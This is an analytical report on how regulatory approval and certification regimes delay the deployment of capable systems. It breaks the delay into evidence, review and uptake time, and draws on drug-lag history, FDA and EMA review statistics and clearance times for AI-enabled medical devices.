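# How approval and certification regimes delay the deployment of capable AI systems

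## What approval regimes require and how to measure the delay they cause

An approval or certification regime forbids a company to sell a product, or an operator to use it, until a public authority (or an organisation the authority recognises) has accepted evidence about it. Governments run such regimes for medicines, many medical devices and aircraft, and in much of the world for cars. The regimes apply to artificial intelligence wherever it does a job they already cover. Software that looks for tumours in a scan usually counts as a medical device, and software that flies an aeroplane is part of a design that aviation officials must certify. Years may therefore pass between a research group publishing a result that shows a system does a task well and the system reaching patients or passengers.

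Regulation accounts for only some of those years. Companies would have spent some of them testing anyway, and hospitals and airlines are slow to adopt new technology even where no law restricts them. To work out the regulator's share, we first need to distinguish the different procedures called "approval".

### The routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. Its *approval* means that its staff have judged from evidence that a product is safe and effective for a stated use. New medicines need approval, with rare exceptions, and so do the riskiest devices, such as mechanical heart valves, through a route called premarket approval. The FDA's guide for consumers explains that the valve's maker must show with valid scientific evidence that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The agency's experts evaluate the results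 of the maker's own testing, and do not develop the product or run its trials.

To get *clearance* for a dialysis machine, its maker files a submission called a 510(k), which must show that the machine is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes this standard as comparative, whereas premarket approval relies on an independent demonstration. The average 510(k) submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. A device of low or moderate risk that is the first of its kind has no predicate, so its maker uses a third route, *De Novo*. Advertisers sometimes write "FDA registered" or "FDA certified" instead, but registration only puts a company and its devices on a list, and the FDA issues no registration certificates to device makers.

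*Certification* is a formal finding that a product meets set technical standards. The usual example is a new airliner. *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the process into seven phases, each with tasks for the manufacturer and for officials. Near the start, the manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. Officials then set the "certification basis", the rules that the aircraft must meet, and can add special conditions where the design is unusual. The manufacturer drafts plans for proving compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and officials judge whether the proposed proof is sound. Ground and flight tests follow. Mass production requires a separate certificate.

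In the United States, by contrast, makers of cars and child safety seats *self-certify*. They declare that their products comply with federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) certifies no vehicles or equipment itself, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Makers must use "reasonable care" when certifying, face civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation, and must notify owners of defects and remedy them.

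Regulators sometimes choose not to enforce a rule, which is called *enforcement discretion*. Whoop, a Boston company that makes fitness trackers, offers a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent that July, accused the company of marketing the feature without clearance or approval. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that officials then considered blood pressure inherently related to medical diagnosis. The agency changed its policy in January 2026 with *General Wellness* (2026), under which a non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure can count as a low-risk wellness product if the maker does not offer it for diagnosis or use it to guide treatment. Whoop altered the feature and its labelling, and the agency closed the case in June. A deputy director wrote in FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026)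 that the agency "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements against the modified version. This in effect permits the feature, but the agency made no finding about the product, and the January policy explicitly cautions that coverage under it does not establish safety or effectiveness.

### Four dates and one gap

For any system that has to pass through one of these routes, four dates matter. *Demonstrated capability* (C) is the day on which someone publishes a result showing that the system performs the task at a stated level, usually under test conditions. *Application* (A) is the day on which the maker files a complete application. *Decision* (D) is the day on which the regulator permits the use. *Routine use* (U) is the day on which the system has become an ordinary part of the work, by whatever threshold the analyst has fixed beforehand. The gap is the time from C to U, and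 it splits exactly:

gap = U − C = (A − C) + (D − A) + (U − D) = evidence time + review time + uptake time

Evidence time is the time a maker spends on trials, documentation and design changes. The maker controls most of it by deciding when to start a trial, how much to spend and when to file. The regulator also strongly affects it by deciding how much evidence is enough.

The regulator accounts for most of the review time, but reviewers send questions, and the clock may run while the applicant answers. Published review times therefore depend on whether that wait is counted. *Changes in the Review Period of Drug Application and a Drug Lag*, a study of South Korean drug applications from 2011 to 2020, includes the wait for the applicant's extra data in the review period. A regulator that stops its clock during the wait will report a shorter review of the same file. In this report, review time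 includes these waits.

Uptake time depends on buyers, insurers, hospital managers and the people who must learn to use the product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the insurance market a de facto regulator because a medicine generally has to be on a formulary (a list of products an insurer will cover) before insurance pays for it.

The scheme fits some routes better than others. A drug company files after its trials, so the trials count as evidence time. An aircraft manufacturer applies before it has flown the aircraft, so most of the testing falls between application and decision, and a long "review" may consist largely of the manufacturer's own work. A self-certified child seat has no application or official decision, so its review time is zero. Whoop's case did not follow the scheme's order, because customers had the feature well before the FDA decided to leave it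 alone.

### The lag between two countries

Analysts have measured the wait for medicines mostly by comparing countries. *Drug lag* is the time by which a medicine reaches one country later than another. If country B decides later than country A, then

lag = D(B) − D(A) = [A(B) − A(A)] + [review time in B − review time in A]

because each decision date is simply an application date plus a review time. The first bracket is the *submission lag*. An invented case shows the sum. A company publishes a result in month 0 showing that its software finds wrist fractures on X-rays as well as specialists do, and then seeks permission in two countries.

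| Month of | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | 0 | 0 |
| Application | 20 | 26 |
| Decision | 29 | 38 |
| Routine use | 47 | 62 |

In country A the gap is 47 months, made up of 20 for evidence, 9 for review and 18 for uptake. In country B it is 62 months, made up of 26 for evidence, 12 for review and 24 for uptake. Country B's decision comes 9 months after country A's. The later application accounts for 6 of those months and the slower review for 3, so country B's regulator is responsible for only a third of the lag.

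*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between drug regulators, attributes late approval in many countries mainly to late submission. In 2022, the submission lag behind the first regulator ranged from 66 days at the European Medicines Agency to 270 days at the Swiss regulator. Drug makers may not be responsible for all of this lag, since the paper stresses that many constraints on filing dates may be outside their control. For example, a company that files late because a country requires extra local data is responding to regulation.

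The arithmetic can go wrong in two ways. *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs*, a study of imported medicines that China licensed between 2007 and 2023, divides the delay behind the United States into the submission delay and the Chinese review time. As defined, their sum exceeds the delay by the length of the FDA's review. Applied to the invented case, the method would give 6 + 12 = 18 months for a lag of 9. The second problem is that the identity holds for each product and for averages, but does not necessarily hold for medians. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a 2026 comparison of cancer drugs, reports medians for the submission gap and the review duration, so a reader cannot simply add them to get the median lag.

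Lag is also a relative measure. Two countries that are equally slow have no lag between them, and patients in both are waiting.

### How much of the gap the regime causes

The delay due to regulation in country A is the 47-month gap minus the gap that would exist without the rule. Without the rule, a careful maker would still test the software, since a product that misses fractures brings lawsuits and loses customers. Hospitals would still have to find the money and train their staff.

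Suppose that without the regime, the maker would have tested for 12 months and hospitals would have taken 21 months to adopt the software. Adoption would have taken three months longer than it did because each hospital would have run its own checks instead of relying on an official finding. The no-rule gap is then 33 months, and the regime caused a net delay of 14 months. It added 8 months of evidence time and 9 months of review, but shortened adoption by 3 months.

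Nobody observes the no-rule gap, so it has to be estimated, and the estimate of the regime's delay depends heavily on it. The delay falls to 8 months if the maker would have tested for 18 months anyway, and rises to 22 months if the maker would have stopped after 4. Much of the disagreement about regulatory delay comes from different estimates of this gap.

The extra testing is probably substantial. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires the firm to test, then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Since the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, firms have an incentive to test more than they otherwise would. A firm with other products in development has a further incentive, because it will face the same officials again and a good reputation can shorten its next wait.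 Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the main cost of such a regime lies in the experiments that come before the decision. A study that counts only review time will therefore tend to miss most of the cost, while one that counts the whole gap will overstate it.

Off-label prescribing gives some indication of how much evidence people gather when no rule requires it. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for others that the agency never assessed. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) cites a survey of American office-based doctors in 2001 in which 73% of off-label uses had little or no scientific support. Taken at face value, this puts the no-rule evidence time, the time people would spend gathering evidence without a rule, close to zero. But the comparison is imperfect, because the drugs had already passed safety testing for another use,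 and doctors were choosing treatments for individual patients, not launching an untried product as a company would.

The averages also leave out every product whose maker gave up or never applied. These products have no decision date, so tables of review times or lags omit them, even if the rule kept them off the market.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

Fourteen months of extra delay is a loss if the fracture software works and a benefit if it does not. A regulator can make two errors. *Wrongful approval* lets a harmful product through, and *wrongful delay* keeps a beneficial one from its users, temporarily or permanently. These names are safer than "type I" and "type II", which many writers use but don't apply consistently. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* (2023) uses type I for approving a drug that is inferior to the alternative, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser use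 type II for approving unsafe drugs.

Requiring more evidence generally makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful delays longer, and weighing the two takes a separate calculation. That weighing is distorted because the victims of delay are harder to see. When a drug injures a patient, a doctor can connect the injury to the drug. A patient who dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured looks like any other patient who died of it, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. The standard example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs that the FDA held back while it ordered long-term animal studies. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, critics estimate that these drugs save ten thousand or more lives a year. That figure is a statistical estimate, and nobody could identify the individual patients who died because of the delay.

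The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok, long-standing critics of the agency, build on this in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*. They argue that only wrongful approvals tend to be corrected, because a bad drug on the market leads to complaints and lawsuits, while people don't complain about a good drug they never had. They quote Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

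The argument has limits, because victims of delay become visible when they organise, as people with AIDS did. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Carpenter on reviews between 1977 and 2000, which found that reviews tended to be shorter for diseases with wealthy patient groups and press coverage. Pressure can also push the FDA towards wrongful approval. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the recommendation of its advisory committee, which had substantial doubts about the drug's safety and efficacy. It is hard to say how much blame and publicity sway the agency in general. Forrest and colleagues searched 35 years of literature for empirical studies of influences on FDA approval other than clinical evidence and found 15, eight of them from two research programmes. Ten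 of the 15 used the speed of approval as a main outcome, which reveals little about whether the decisions were right.

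## Drug review times and drug lag since 1962

Medicines have the longest record of any product that needs a regulator's permission. In the United States, the wait for them grew sharply after 1962, and only one part of it became shorter after 1992.

Under the drug law of 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and could begin selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for the sedative thalidomide, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris amendments. Companies now also had to supply "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug worked for its stated use, and could no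 longer sell it without the FDA's explicit approval. The law gave the agency 180 days to decide, a limit it routinely missed.

Drugs took longer to test and to review. Companies needed larger and better-controlled trials before they could file, and reviewers had more to read. Reviews had usually taken well under a year, but by the late 1960s they were taking two years or more.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, measured the effect by comparing the new drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. In a 1973 paper, he found nearly four times as many available only in Britain as only in the United States. Britain regulated new drugs more lightly in those years. From 1964 companies voluntarily submitted them to a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which judged safety but did not ask for the proof of efficacy that the United States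 required. The lag could also differ between uses of the same drug. British doctors had the beta blocker propranolol from the mid-1960s, while the FDA approved it for irregular heartbeat in 1967, for angina in 1973 and for high blood pressure only in 1976.

Wardell's count measured access to drugs, but it could not show how many of the missing drugs were worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of that, also in 1973. "Drug lag" nevertheless became a standing complaint against the FDA, and for two decades critics were broadly right that new drugs reached the United States late.

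### Fees in exchange for deadlines

At the start of the 1990s, an FDA review still took around two years. The agency had too few reviewers, and drug companies were willing to pay for more in exchange for faster decisions. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Companies pay fees towards the review of their drugs, and the FDA commits to performance goals, chiefly deadlines. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, Congress has renewed the law every five years, each time with new goals that the agency works out with industry, patient groups and others. The current version runs to September 2027.

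According to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, a trade tracker of pending decisions, the FDA should act on a drug with a new active ingredient within 12 months of receiving the application, or within eight under priority review, which it reserves for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition. Both periods include two months at the start to check that the application is fit to review. For other applications, such as a new formulation of an existing drug, the FDA has ten months, or six under priority review. It can add three months if the company sends a major amendment.

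The agency aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications, and it largely does. For applications that arrived in fiscal year 2024, it reached that level on all ten of its review goals. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees, which together with ordinary public funding paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

The FDA can meet a review deadline by refusing to approve a drug. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends a "complete response letter", which ends that cycle of review. The company may then gather more data and resubmit, which starts a new cycle, usually with a six-month deadline. The FDA reported in *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) that it met the deadline for 44 of the 46 novel drugs its drug centre approved in 2025, and approved 39 (85%) in the first cycle. That percentage covers only drugs that were approved.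 Among all applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the first-cycle approval rate was 76% for priority reviews and 68% for standard ones.

Repeat review cycles also make approval times harder to measure. Some drugs win approval several years after the company first applied, so the FDA can only estimate the median approval time for recent applications, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024*.

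The FDA credits PDUFA with much shorter reviews and says the agency kept its standards, though whether faster review harmed patients is disputed. PDUFA introduced fees and deadlines together, so timing alone cannot show which shortened reviews more.

### The lag reverses

By 2004 the FDA was the fastest of six major regulators, approving new drugs in about 400 days while Health Canada took more than 900, according to an analysis summarised by RAPS (2015), a professional society for regulatory staff. The analysis was by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a London organisation that compares the same six agencies every year.

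Cancer drugs show the reversal most clearly. *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025), by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that promotes faster drug development, compares the 152 new cancer drugs that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2003 and 2024. The FDA was first for 143 of them, or 94%, and its median review took 207 days, against 422 at the EMA. Earlier filing in the United States explains only some of this. Companies applied to the EMA first or to both agencies at once for 40 of the drugs, and the FDA still decided first on 34 of those.

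The American lead is narrower outside cancer. Pink Sheet's *Pharma Looks To America First* found that US approval came first for 80% of the products approved in both the United States and Europe, typically by almost six months. Where Europe was first, it led by a median of 13 months. Such a long gap can occur when a company files late in the United States or the FDA rejects the drug at the first attempt.

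### Current review times

The most recent complete set of CIRS medians for both speed and submission lag covers 2024. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) mistakenly dates the figures to 2014. The same article quotes CIRS as putting the gap between the fastest and slowest agencies at 154 days in 2024, which is exactly the difference between the Japanese and Swiss medians. The Swiss regulator's own summary of that year's CIRS study (Swissmedic, 2025) also gives the Swiss median as 444 days. The 2025 lags in the table come from Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). All the figures are for drugs with a new active substance.

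| Regulator | Median time to approval, 2024 (days) | Median submission lag, 2024 (days) | Median submission lag, 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 | 727 | 807 |
| United States (FDA) | 356 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 363 | 262 | 670 |
| Australia | 369 | 219 | 700 |
| European Union (EMA) | 430 | 49 | 69 |
| Switzerland | 444 | 417 | 569 |

Japan has the fastest reviewers but receives applications last, typically about two years after the company first applied elsewhere, so review speed has little to do with how long Japanese patients wait. The lags for Canada and Australia more than doubled in one year, but some of that increase is probably noise, since Canada approved only 24 such drugs in 2024 and Australia 33.

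Swissmedic reports that the median time to approval in 2025 was 448 days at the EMA and 413 at Swissmedic. The EMA's median has changed little in a decade. Clarivate's *The impact of the changing regulatory environment* cites CIRS figures for 2016 of 422 days at the EMA and 333 at the FDA. The gap between the fastest and slowest agencies narrowed from 356 days in 2007 to 170 in 2016, and by only 16 days since then.

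An agency's median also depends on which drugs the analyst counts. The FDA's median of 356 days agrees with the 11.7 months in Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* because both cover the new drugs the FDA approved in 2024. The FDA median in Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026), a joint study with the Swiss drug industry, is only 266 days. That study covers drugs that Switzerland approved in 2025, so it leaves out every FDA-approved drug that had not reached Switzerland. Companies probably take their more promising drugs abroad, and those tend to pass FDA review quickly.

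### Why medians do not add up

Papanicolas and colleagues (2026) give the fullest breakdown of drug lag into its parts in *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays Among The FDA*. They identified the 241 new drugs that the FDA or the EMA approved between 2014 and 2018 and followed each through five regulators until the end of 2022. Craven (2026) lists the medians in *Study*, a news article on the paper.

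| Regulator | Submission lag behind first filing (months) | Review time (months) | Approval after the FDA's (months) | Share of the 241 drugs approved by end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 0 | 9.6 | – | 98% |
| EMA | 0.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 85% |
| Canada | 7.9 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 71% |
| Japan | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 49% |
| Australia | 18.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 63% |

For a single drug, the approval lag is exactly the submission lag plus the difference in review time. With the EMA's medians, this sum is 0.6 + (14.1 − 9.6) = 5.1 months, close to the observed median of 5.2. With Australia's medians, it is 18.5 + (11.6 − 9.6) = 20.5 months, but the observed median is 11.9.

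The median submission lag and the median difference in review time need not add up to the median total lag, because the middle drug on one list may not be the middle drug on another. Suppose three drugs reach country B with submission lags of 0, 1 and 20 months, and its regulator takes 9, 0 and 3 months longer than country A's to review them. The medians are 1 and 3 months, which sum to 4. The total lags are 9, 1 and 23 months, and their median is 9. Averages do add up. The average submission lag is 7 months and the average difference in review time is 4, which sum to the average total lag of 11.

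The Australian figures have two further problems. Papanicolas and colleagues lacked the submission date for 71 of the 151 drugs that Australia approved, so the 18.5-month submission lag is based on about half of them, while the 11.9-month approval lag could be calculated from approval dates alone. They also measured submission lag from the first filing anywhere, which was with the EMA for about a quarter of the drugs, but measured approval lag from the FDA's decision. The Swiss figures have a similar mismatch. In Swissmedic's benchmarking study for 2025, companies filed in Switzerland a median of 362 days after filing with the EMA, and the Swiss review was about a month shorter than the EMA's, yet Swiss approval came only 212 days after Europe's.

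Papanicolas and colleagues conclude that new drugs reach some countries later more because companies apply later there than because regulators take longer to review them. Their medians support this for Canada, Japan and Australia. In the European Union, however, the medians suggest that longer review explains more of the delay, because the EMA received applications almost as early as the FDA and then took 4.5 months longer to review them.

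Companies seem to file late mainly for commercial reasons. Drugs that health authorities in Canada, France or Germany judged to be of moderate or high added benefit went to regulators about six months earlier, on average, than drugs of low benefit. Larger markets and higher launch prices were also associated with earlier filing. In countries that negotiate prices, a company may expect a low price for a drug of modest benefit. Some countries also base their prices on what others pay, so launching early in a low-price country can reduce a company's revenue elsewhere. Papanicolas and colleagues do not claim that any of these associations is causal.

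### The EMA's stopped clock

Part of the EMA's longer review is time the company spends answering questions. According to the EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the agency has at most 210 days to assess an application, but it stops the clock whenever it asks the company for more information and restarts it when the reply arrives. The EMA then sends its opinion to the European Commission, which makes the legal decision within 67 days.

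The two limits add up to 277 days, but the whole procedure took an average of 421 days, or about 14 months, in 2025. If the EMA and the Commission both kept to their limits, the clock must have been stopped for an average of at least 144 days, about a third of the total.

The FDA's review clock keeps running while a company answers ordinary questions. A company that cannot answer in time risks a refusal, and the months it then spends repairing the application fall between two review cycles. Because the two systems record the applicant's working time in different places, the only fair way to compare them is by total time from first application to approval. The regulator is not responsible for all of the stopped time, since the company decides how quickly to reply. For Swiss applications that relied on a foreign regulator's assessment in 2025, Swissmedic attributes 132 of the 307 days to the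 companies.

European Union institutions agreed in December 2025 to cut the EMA's limit from 210 days to 180. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine approval times in Europe to be cut by almost 15%* gives the saving as a share of that limit. Thirty days off the 421-day average would be a 7% cut, or less if the EMA asks more questions to make up for the lost time.

### Nine years from first trial to payment

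Regulatory review is a small part of a drug's path from laboratory to patient. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports a study by Hediger, Glaus and colleagues of drugs approved between 2014 and 2024 in four countries, including 519 in the United States. They divided each drug's path into clinical development (from the first human trial to the application), regulatory review, and the wait from approval to a decision by public insurers to pay. The median total was 9.3 years in the United States, 8.9 in Germany, 9.8 in Switzerland and 11.1 in France. Clinical development was the longest part in all four countries.

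The median review of 356 days is roughly a tenth of the 9.3-year median, but the comparison is approximate because the two medians cover different sets of drugs. The 9.3-year figure includes only drugs that succeeded. It is also longer than the gap between demonstrated capability and routine use, because it starts before anyone has shown that the drug works.

In the United States, the median total time rose from 9.0 years for drugs approved between January 2014 and August 2017 to 9.35 years for those approved between May 2021 and December 2024. Hediger and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to longer clinical development and slower payment decisions. France had the largest increase, from 9.82 to 12.18 years, and its payment decisions in particular became slower. Germany's total fell slightly.

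In the United States, even drugs that used the expedited routes for urgent drugs lost their speed advantage. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets*, drugs that used at least one of these routes took 8.93 years in the earliest period, compared with 9.17 for the rest. In the latest period, they took 9.35 years, compared with 9.22. The routes may still have saved time for the drugs that used them, since those drugs can differ from the others in ways that slow their trials.

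### Drugs that never arrive

Lag figures omit any drug whose maker never applied in the second country, although patients there wait longest of all.

Wilsdon, Sablek and colleagues (2026) tried to count these drugs in *Europe's pharmaceutical innovation gap*. They work for the consultancy Charles River Associates. The report was commissioned and published by vfa, the association of Germany's research-based drug companies, which wants better commercial conditions for its members. Of 526 novel medicines that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2025, 193 (37%) had no EMA approval. Germany had authorised 18 of those nationally, leaving 175 that German patients could not get through ordinary channels. Companies had never submitted 117 of the 175 to the EMA. Most of the others were under review, withdrawn or refused.

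The median lag is longer if it includes drugs that were never submitted to the EMA. Suppose 100 typical FDA approvals are ranked by how long the EMA took to follow, with the 37 that lack EMA approval at the end. The median is the 50th drug, about four-fifths of the way through the 63 that the EMA approved, so its lag must be well above the median for those 63. It is probably still under two years, since 89% of the drugs that the FDA approved first and the EMA approved later had a lag shorter than that.

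The 37% overstates the share of drugs that will never reach Europe, because a drug that the FDA approved in 2025 has had little time to get there. IQVIA's *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026), which the data company produced for the European drug-industry association EFPIA, reports that the EMA had approved 77% of the FDA's new drugs from 2021 but only 38% of those from 2025. Older drugs give a better idea of the final figure. The counts in Papanicolas and colleagues' study imply that 202 of their 241 drugs had both approvals by the end of 2022, so the EMA had not approved 35 of the 237 that the FDA had (15%). However, their sample excludes cell and gene therapies, and small companies have since become more important. Wilsdon and colleagues found that 92% of the medicines from companies with revenue under $1 billion won FDA approval, but only 51% won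 EMA approval. The share that never reaches Europe is therefore probably between 15% and 37%.

It is less clear whether Europeans are missing much. Wilsdon and colleagues stress that 66% of the medicines missing from Germany had at least one FDA designation, such as fast track or orphan status (for rare diseases), which they take as a sign of high value. But the FDA often grants these designations early, based on the disease or preliminary results. Papanicolas and colleagues used health authorities' judgements of benefit, made after seeing the evidence, and found that companies submitted 98% of the drugs of moderate or high benefit to the EMA, against 81% of those of low benefit. By that measure, most of the drugs that companies don't submit are the less useful ones.

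The United States also lacks some drugs approved elsewhere. Wilsdon and colleagues found that the FDA had not approved 185 of the 711 novel medicines that the United States, the European Union or China approved between 2016 and 2025. In 2025, China's regulator was the first of the three to approve in 36% of cases, and the FDA was first in 50%. IQVIA looked at seven regulators and found that all seven had approved only 4% of the 647 new medicines of 2021 to 2025.

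### What a forecaster can take from the record

Fees and deadlines shortened the time between application and decision, mostly in the early years. The FDA's median review time was about 400 days in 2004, 333 in 2016 and 356 in 2024, so two decades of further fees and renewals have brought only a modest improvement. Reviewers now work close to the deadline, and the median will probably stay near a year unless Congress or the FDA changes the deadline.

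That makes the decision date relatively easy to forecast once a company has filed. A novel drug application that the FDA receives in January 2027 should get an answer by September under priority review, or by January 2028 under standard review. At recent rates, that answer will be an approval for about three in four priority reviews and two in three standard ones. After a refusal, the company has to fix the application, which can take years, and the FDA then usually needs another six months to review it.

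The time it takes to gather evidence for a drug has not shrunk, and no deadline governs it. PDUFA now includes goals for the FDA's work with companies during trials, such as holding meetings and replying to trial plans. The agency met 25 of 32 procedural goals of this general kind for fiscal year 2024. But a quick reply from the FDA does not speed up patient enrolment or disease progression. In February 2026 the agency changed its default requirement from two main trials to one, which could affect evidence gathering, the longer part of the wait. Drugs developed under the new default will take years to appear in the approval data.

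The FDA also has a voucher scheme that aims to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Even if it works as intended, it would save eight to eleven months, or 7% to 10% of the median time from first trial to payment.

A forecaster can estimate when a drug will reach the European Union by starting from the date of the US application and adding about 14 months for review and a month or two for later filing, while leaving a substantial chance that the drug never arrives. For Japan, Canada or Australia, the main uncertainty is when the company will apply, which the expected price and market size predict better than the regulator's review times do.

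## Clearance times for AI-enabled medical devices

Most medical AI reaches American patients as a device, so the FDA's device reviewers evaluate it, and its maker usually has a shorter wait than a drug company. If a similar product is already on the market, the review typically takes about five months. Review of a first-of-its-kind product typically takes about a year, and many of these applications fail.

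### How a maker ends up on a route

A company that had built the wrist-fracture software in the invented case above would first write a statement of intended use, such as that the software helps doctors find wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. This statement affects the regulatory route more than the algorithm does, because the FDA groups devices by their purpose and the harm they could do.

The company then searches the FDA's public records for a predicate, a device lawfully on sale with the same intended use. In May 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for OsteoDetect, a program that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, so a company applying today with a similar program would find one.

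The company then compares its device's technology with the predicate's. The two may differ, as long as the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new neural network can therefore be equivalent to an older one, or to a program that uses no machine learning. If the comparison supports equivalence, the company files a 510(k). If it does not, or if there is no predicate, the company must use De Novo or, for the highest-risk devices, premarket approval.

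Companies often check their choice with FDA first, through a "Pre-Submission". According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* on devices for fiscal year 2025, staff must send written feedback within 70 days. The agency received 4,502 of these requests that year, 26% more than the average of the previous five years. Because this stage comes before the application, it counts as evidence time, and published review times leave it out.

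A predicate shortens the wait in two ways. The company has to show only that its product is as safe and effective as the older device, which for image-reading software often means a test on stored scans with known answers. Reviewers also already know which tests to ask for. With a De Novo request, they have to work out which tests are needed and then write rules ("special controls") for every later device of the same kind. Once the FDA grants the request, competitors can cite the new device as their predicate.

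### Where the days go

Device makers, like drug companies, pay fees in return for review deadlines. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives results up to 30 June 2026. The table shows average days for submissions received in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), the latest year for which the agency has decided nearly all submissions.

| Route | Deadline (FDA days) | Days with the FDA | Days with the applicant | Total days |
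|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), all devices | 90 | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| 510(k), radiology office | 90 | 75 | 67 | 142 |
| De Novo | 150 | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| Premarket approval without an advisory committee | 180 | 171 | 149 | 320 |

The FDA's review clock starts on the day the agency receives a submission complete enough to review. It stops when reviewers send the company a list of deficiencies, which the company has up to 180 days to answer. Applicants' response time makes up roughly half of the total on all four lines. Two in five De Novo applicants took about 177 days or more to answer.

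FDA reviewers tend to finish close to the deadline. Three in five 510(k) decisions took at least 85 of the 90 days allowed. The agency met that deadline for 99% of 510(k)s from fiscal year 2024 but missed a second goal, for total time, which it shares with industry because the total includes the applicant's days. The average was 139 days by the agreed method of calculation, against a goal of 124. The goal for fiscal year 2025 is 112 days. The plain average for that year is 141 days, with a few slow cases still open, so the FDA will almost certainly miss that goal too.

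According to MedTech Dive (2026), the draft of the next fee agreement would set the FDA's 510(k) goal at 128 days in 2028 and lower it to 112 days by 2032. The FDA originally promised 112 days for 2025.

### Times for AI devices

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The median time from submission to decision was 151 days for the 159 devices that went through 510(k) and 372 days for the nine that went through De Novo. Across all 168, times ranged from 23 to 887 days. Radiology devices were significantly faster than the rest, with a median of 146 days. American companies waited about as long as foreign ones.

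The 221-day difference between the routes is about twice the gap between the FDA's averages for all devices. Nine devices are too few for a precise estimate, and the two sources count differently. The researchers included only successful requests and counted from the original submission date, while the FDA counts from the day it receives a version complete enough to accept. Some of the nine may also have applied when De Novo reviews were slower. The FDA reports that total time averaged 369 days for De Novo requests received in fiscal year 2021 and 240 days for those received in fiscal year 2024.

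Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) gives a median of 142 days and an average of 150 across 295 AI clearances in 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with these submissions, used AI to identify the devices and published before the year had ended, so its count is incomplete. In the FDA's own data, the radiology office, which handles most medical AI, also averaged 150 days for the 510(k)s it received in fiscal year 2025. That was up from 135 days for 2023 submissions and 142 for 2024 because both reviewers and applicants took longer, while the average for all devices barely changed.

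The average time for all 510(k) clearances rose by seven or eight days in the first half of 2026, to roughly 156 days, according to an analysis of FDA data by the investment bank BTIG that MedTech Dive (2026) reported. The time for De Novo grants rose by just over 8%. The average for premarket approvals rose from about 402 days to nearly 599, but only 23 devices were involved and a few outliers drove the increase. The FDA cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and is now trying to hire more than 2,000 people. The cuts are a plausible cause of the slowdown, though BTIG's averages are not enough to establish this.

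The FDA's tables show a much lower average of 87 days for 510(k)s received in fiscal year 2026. By the end of June, however, the agency had decided only 964 of the 2,454 it had accepted, so the average reflects the quicker decisions. BTIG avoids this bias by grouping devices by clearance date.

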